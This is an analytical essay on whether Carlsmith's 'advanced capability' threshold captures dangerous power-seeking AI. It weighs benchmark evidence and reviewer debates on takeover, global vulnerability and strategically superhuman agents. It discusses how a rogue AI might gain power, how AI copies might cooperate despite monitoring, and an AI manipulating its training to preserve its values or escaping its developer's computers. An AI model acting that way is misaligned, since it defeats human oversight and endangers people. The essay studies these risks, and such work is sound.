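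AI systems still score well below the maximum on harder tests. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the coding company Cognition introduced a test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept a change written by an AI system. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest of the models it compared. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, giving AI agents real freelance projects and measuring how often their results are at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's announcement gave a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

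This is very fast progress, but the model still fails at more than half of the projects. Both tests also set a lower bar than Carlsmith, who requires AI to outperform the best humans. Even a score of 100% wouldn't prove that it does, because a maintainer can accept a change that isn't the best anyone could write, and a freelancer who completes a project competently may be far from the top of the profession.

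Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

#### Persuasion and strategy

Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned a bonus for being persuasive. Each tried to steer quiz-takers towards right or wrong answers in live conversation, and the model was more successful at both. But the human persuaders were ordinary online participants, and persuading someone to choose a quiz answer is much easier than winning an election or running an influence campaign.

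In strategy, Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game about forming and betraying alliances, in 2022 and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. That is impressive but not better than the best humans, and skill at the game gives a player little real power. Both systems are old by the standards of late 2026, so these results are best read as a minimum for what AI can do now.

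#### The loose and strict readings

On the loose reading, a substantial part of a field counts as the task, and results from tests count as evidence. Finding proofs that eluded the best mathematicians then counts as outperforming the best humans at scientific research, and there is a good case from the AISI result that AI also outperforms the best humans at hacking. Advanced capability requires only one such task, so AI has it on this reading.

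The strict reading requires a system to do nearly all of a broad job, in realistic conditions, better than the best people who do it. Current AI falls short in research and engineering, where it still needs people to catch its mistakes. Hacking is harder to judge because there is no fair comparison between AI models and top human hackers working against active defenders. The models might well do better in such a comparison.

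The clearest evidence for each part of the definition comes from a different task. AI most obviously beats the best humans in pure mathematics, but a new proof usually gives its discoverer little power. Breaking into networks clearly gives power, but the evidence that AI does it better than the best humans is weaker.

Neither reading settles the timelines premise. Someone who accepts the loose reading would still need to show that the same system also plans and has strategic awareness before setting the first factor to 1.

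AI may not stay below the strict threshold for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A system could therefore pass the threshold some time before anyone has a test that shows it.

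## Is outperforming the best humans the right threshold?

Several of Carlsmith's reviewers doubted that beating the best humans at an important task would make an AI system very dangerous. Humans might also lose power to AI that never beats the best of them at anything.

### Does the standard move?

The phrase "today's world" in Carlsmith's definition could mean the world in 2021 or the world at the time someone applies the definition. Suppose a hacking system could have robbed any bank in 2021 but later can't, because every bank has adopted AI security. The system still has advanced capability under the 2021 reading, even though the skill no longer brings much power, but it doesn't under the other reading.

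Carlsmith seems to have intended the second meaning, judging by his exchange with Ben Garfinkel. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel suggested a simpler definition, on which an APS system can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant, lasting power over its users. Carlsmith replied that he had meant to tie "advanced" to the present day, so that a system could still count as APS if it didn't gain much power because everyone else had improved their defences. He also thought Garfinkel's definition would include systems that generate plans without using them to pursue any objective.

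So the standard mostly doesn't change, but a list of tasks based on 2021 would leave out skills that become a source of power later. For example, skill at operating robots gave people little power in 2021 but could give them a great deal once robots run most factories.

The definition is also vague about how much power is "significant" and how much of a job counts as a task. Carlsmith accepts this vagueness because he thinks his discussion doesn't depend heavily on the details, and he invites readers to use a more precise definition if they have one. That seems right for his reasoning about why planners seek power, which applies in much the same way to a range of systems. It is less convincing for the timelines premise, because estimating the probability of an event requires some idea of what would count as that event. One reviewer, an anonymous computer scientist, had reservations about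 the definition of APS systems and wanted more discussion of the technology that would surround them.

### Skill, organisations and power

A good team of hackers might outperform even the best individual hacker. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes organised groups as intelligences that routinely outperform individual humans. Its preliminary look at the evidence suggests that individuals often lose to groups of similar average intelligence in direct competition on cognitive tasks. Carlsmith accepts that an AI system could outperform the best individual workers by a wide margin and still not outperform the best human collectives, which would have the best available technology, including aligned AI.

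For some tasks, though, his definition already requires more than outperforming an individual. Garfinkel noted that large networks of people do most of the work that Carlsmith lists. Thousands of people with different skills have worked on the International Space Station, for example, and a system that almost fully automated such engineering would have to replace the whole network. Carlsmith agreed. The requirement for near-full automation is therefore very hard to meet in engineering and much easier to meet in persuasion, which one talented person can do alone.

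A system that meets either threshold may still fail to gain power. Carlsmith says that success depends on both the system's absolute capability and the strength of its opposition, and he cites the researcher Eric Drexler's distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers". Some skills seem much more useful for gaining power than others. In his replies to Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith says that nanotechnology and biotechnology often seem uniquely scary, especially alongside almost unlimited hacking ability. Without those, he finds it harder to describe how one AI system could take over the world through persuasion, economic productivity or conventional weapons. His definition treats persuasion and hacking alike, so two systems that meet it could differ enormously in how dangerous they are.

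Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thinks the opposition to a rogue AI system would usually win. He sees human society as a collection of "depraved agents" that keep one another in check. He considers China a misaligned and probably power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and he thinks competition generally contains such agents. A rogue AI system would face the same kind of resistance, along with AI built for cyber defence. It would also depend on computer chips, and a government could use its navy to stop chip shipments or fire missiles at the data centres.

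Carlsmith replied that AI systems could keep one another in check and still leave humans powerless. He imagines a world of very powerful APS systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They are evenly matched, so none takes over, but humans can no longer compete with any of them. Chimpanzees are in a similar position today, since they have no say in what happens to the world even though no single human rules it.

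He sees two ways for humans to stay competitive. They could learn to build aligned APS systems that are as capable as the misaligned ones, or they could rely on other advantages, such as existing military power, control over computing, and AI tools that don't plan. Another reviewer, Ben Levinstein, wanted the report to pay more attention to both. Carlsmith thinks the second would be a temporary fix, if it worked at all, because the misaligned systems would keep improving. Aschenbrenner also suggested setting AI systems against each other, but people who want their own misaligned system to win a fight have a reason to give it more resources and freedom.

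The comparison with China has another weakness. Carlsmith notes that human organisations can be much more capable than individuals, but human abilities still limit them and human values still guide them in important ways. An organisation made entirely of AI systems would lack both constraints.

Aschenbrenner's argument works well for a single system that has only just crossed the threshold. Governments, companies and other AI systems would have reasons to stop it, and they would control most of the world's resources. The argument works less well if APS systems already do most of the world's security work and military planning, because many of the systems expected to stop it might also seek power.

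### Could weaker systems be enough?

Suppose a company runs a million copies of an AI system that is as good as a competent engineer but far from as good as the best humans. Together, the copies might design things that no human team could. Carlsmith's definition can cover this case because it allows one system to consist of many smaller ones. If the copies jointly outperform the best humans at engineering, they have advanced capability.

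But more copies don't always produce better work. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* examines teams of AI agents on benchmarks that include two sets of software tasks, and identifies a level of ability beyond which extra agents are unlikely to help. On the two software benchmarks, this cut-off correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of the configurations used to check it. The paper presents the cut-off as a practical rule, not a universal principle, and it may not extend to bigger projects. One agent can often fix a software bug alone, but building a space station would take a single agent far too long.

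The copies would also have to cooperate. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith tentatively suggests counting each copy of a model as a separate AI. Copies of the same model are likely to share goals, but each might want power only for itself, and developers might monitor the messages between them. A million copies that never worked together would be hard to describe as one system. If they did cooperate, they could be formidable. Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much advantage a superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast, easily copied AI systems only somewhat more intelligent than humans.

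Garfinkel thought that the difference between a unified system and a collection could matter a lot. Large institutions might be a better guide to a collection's behaviour than human psychology, and its problems might come from how people had connected the parts, not from how they had trained each one. He was more optimistic about collections, partly because keeping people involved at certain points might work better. Carlsmith agreed that collections gave more cause for optimism. He added that Google is an agent in some sense, but that treating it as a very big human would often lead to wrong predictions about its behaviour.

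People could also lose power to AI that is merely faster or cheaper than they are. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become "agent-only" where AI agents outcompete people on speed or cost. A bank, for instance, might hand all its lending decisions to agents that are worse than its best loan officer but cost almost nothing. If enough institutions did the same, most people could have little influence over the economy, even if none of the agents had sought power.

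Carlsmith's argument mostly leaves this out. Garfinkel asked him about *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a world dominated by emulated human minds. Carlsmith tends to count such minds as human. But if they weren't, and they had gained all the power through voluntary trades that most humans wouldn't have wanted on reflection, he would call this an edge case for his definition of disempowerment, one that could well matter in practice. Levinstein also raised the possibility that people would voluntarily hand power to AI systems.

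None of this refutes Carlsmith, who says at the outset that he is examining one specific worry among many. He told Soares that his timelines condition was "fairly minimal" and close to what the instrumental convergence argument requires. His small allowance for catastrophes outside the six premises also covers power-seeking by weaker systems. But advanced capability is a poor guide to gradual loss of influence, which depends more on how cheap AI is and how widely people use it. Even if AI systems don't try to keep power, the companies that profit from them might stop people from taking it back.

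### How much lies above the threshold?

Advanced capability covers both a system slightly better than the best human hacker and one that can design weapons no human understands. Carlsmith warns against confusing "better than human" with "arbitrarily capable", and says that misaligned APS systems could fall at many points in between. His 40% probability for the disempowerment premise easily allows for systems that can do a trillion dollars of damage but can't permanently disempower humanity.

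Soares thinks few systems would fall within that range, because small improvements in the quality of thinking can make a huge difference to what it achieves. A designer who gets 90% of the way to working nanomachines doesn't end up with machines that have 90% of the effect. Similarly, Soares expects he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. AI could therefore go from fairly harmless to lethal very quickly, with few trillion-dollar disasters along the way as warnings.

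Carlsmith doubted the comparison with flight. The first aeroplanes travelled only hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic took much longer, even though the line between machines that can fly and machines that can't seems sharp. He found the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing. He also said he had been thinking about revising the disempowerment premise to reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment.

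Carlsmith made a similar point in reply to Aschenbrenner, who had imagined a frightening AI failure that people contained, followed by a moratorium on such systems. Carlsmith suspected that few systems would be capable enough to scare the world into a moratorium but not capable enough to win.

The difference matters to the final estimate. In his quick estimates for all six premises, Soares gave a 95% chance that trillion-dollar failures would grow into human disempowerment. If Carlsmith replaced his 40% with that figure and changed nothing else, his original total would rise from about 5% to about 12%.

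But Soares and Carlsmith weren't picturing the same systems. Soares says he used his own concept of AI worth worrying about, which is roughly AI that can carry out long and deep enough chains of thought to reach what he calls "the Scary Stuff", such as nanotechnology. A system that was superhuman only at persuasion would probably not qualify. He acknowledges that this difference might explain some of the apparent disagreement. Carlsmith's threshold is low enough to include both kinds of system, so two readers can reach different conclusions and each be right about the system they have in mind.

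Carlsmith and Soares also disagree about how much time people would have once AI crossed the threshold. Carlsmith expects years of work with APS systems advanced enough to teach researchers about the real problem. Soares expects a much shorter period, too short to solve alignment in. AI hacking improved fast in 2026 but in visible steps, which fits Carlsmith's picture somewhat better. However, this is little evidence of whether the damage AI can do will also grow in steps.

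### Thresholds that include the opposition

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith sets no separate capability threshold. He asks whether an AI system plans in the relevant way, whether it cares about outcomes far enough ahead, and whether seeking power is its best option overall. Capability matters mainly because it improves the system's options. The APS definition has no condition about how far ahead the system cares about outcomes. An AI system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computers, but it might not have time to hack into them.

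The essay also introduces "global vulnerability conditions", which describe the world as a whole rather than any one system. Humanity is in such a condition when it keeps its power only because people successfully restrict what AI systems can do, because the systems choose not to seize power, or because of some mix of the two. Carlsmith contrasts this with local vulnerability, in which a failure would be bad but wouldn't seriously risk a full loss of control. For example, an AI system might be able to manipulate its training to keep its values the same, but be unable to escape its developer's computers.

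Global vulnerability can take several forms. In the most extreme, a single system has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. In others, no system could succeed alone, but several could by working together or by going rogue separately. Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid the extreme case, but his optimism depends on help from other powerful AI systems, and relying on them creates its own vulnerability. He thinks the default path to superintelligent agents leads to some form of global vulnerability.

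This approach deals with the objection that skill isn't power, because it accounts for defences and rival systems from the start. Its drawback is that nobody can establish global vulnerability by testing a model. Evaluators can check whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but whether the world could withstand an attack by that model depends on everyone else's security and AI.

The online essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* also applies a threshold to individual agents but sets it much higher. It recommends watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. The relevant skills include predicting how people will behave, building coalitions, and planning and acquiring resources over several years. World-class CEOs, military officers and statesmen tend to have these skills. Other skills matter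 much less, because a good strategist can hire people who have them. For example, an AI system that can't physically solve a Rubik's Cube can pay someone to do it.

Whether an AI system is strategically superhuman also depends on its resources. A system running on a laptop qualifies only if it has the means to act as effectively as the most capable human groups. A superhuman hacker with no money and a poor understanding of people would have advanced capability but would fall far short of this standard.

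One commenter objected that the threshold will rise as people use AI to become better strategists, so an AI system might never outperform the best humans, however powerful it became. Carlsmith accepted that people could stay ahead in this way but didn't rely on it, because AI systems could adopt many of the same improvements. He also conceded that "advanced capability" is as vague as other AI milestones.

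| Threshold | What has to be true | Does it depend on resources or opposition? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | AI outperforms the best humans at some task that grants power | No, beyond the link to today's world |
| Garfinkel's version of an APS system | AI can foresee actions that would probably give it lasting power over its users | Yes |
| Soares's concept | AI can think deeply enough to reach extremely dangerous technologies | Not explicitly |
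| Global vulnerability | Humans keep power only by restricting AI, or because AI doesn't seize it | Yes |
| Strategically superhuman | AI is better than the best human groups at real-world strategy | Yes |

Strategic superiority over the best human groups is much closer than advanced capability to the danger Carlsmith has in mind, but that also makes it a poor warning sign. By the time anyone recognised that an AI system could outmanoeuvre a major government with the money and allies it already had, the system might be impossible to restrain. Advanced capability will produce more false alarms, but evaluators can look for it in a laboratory, before the system has any money or allies.
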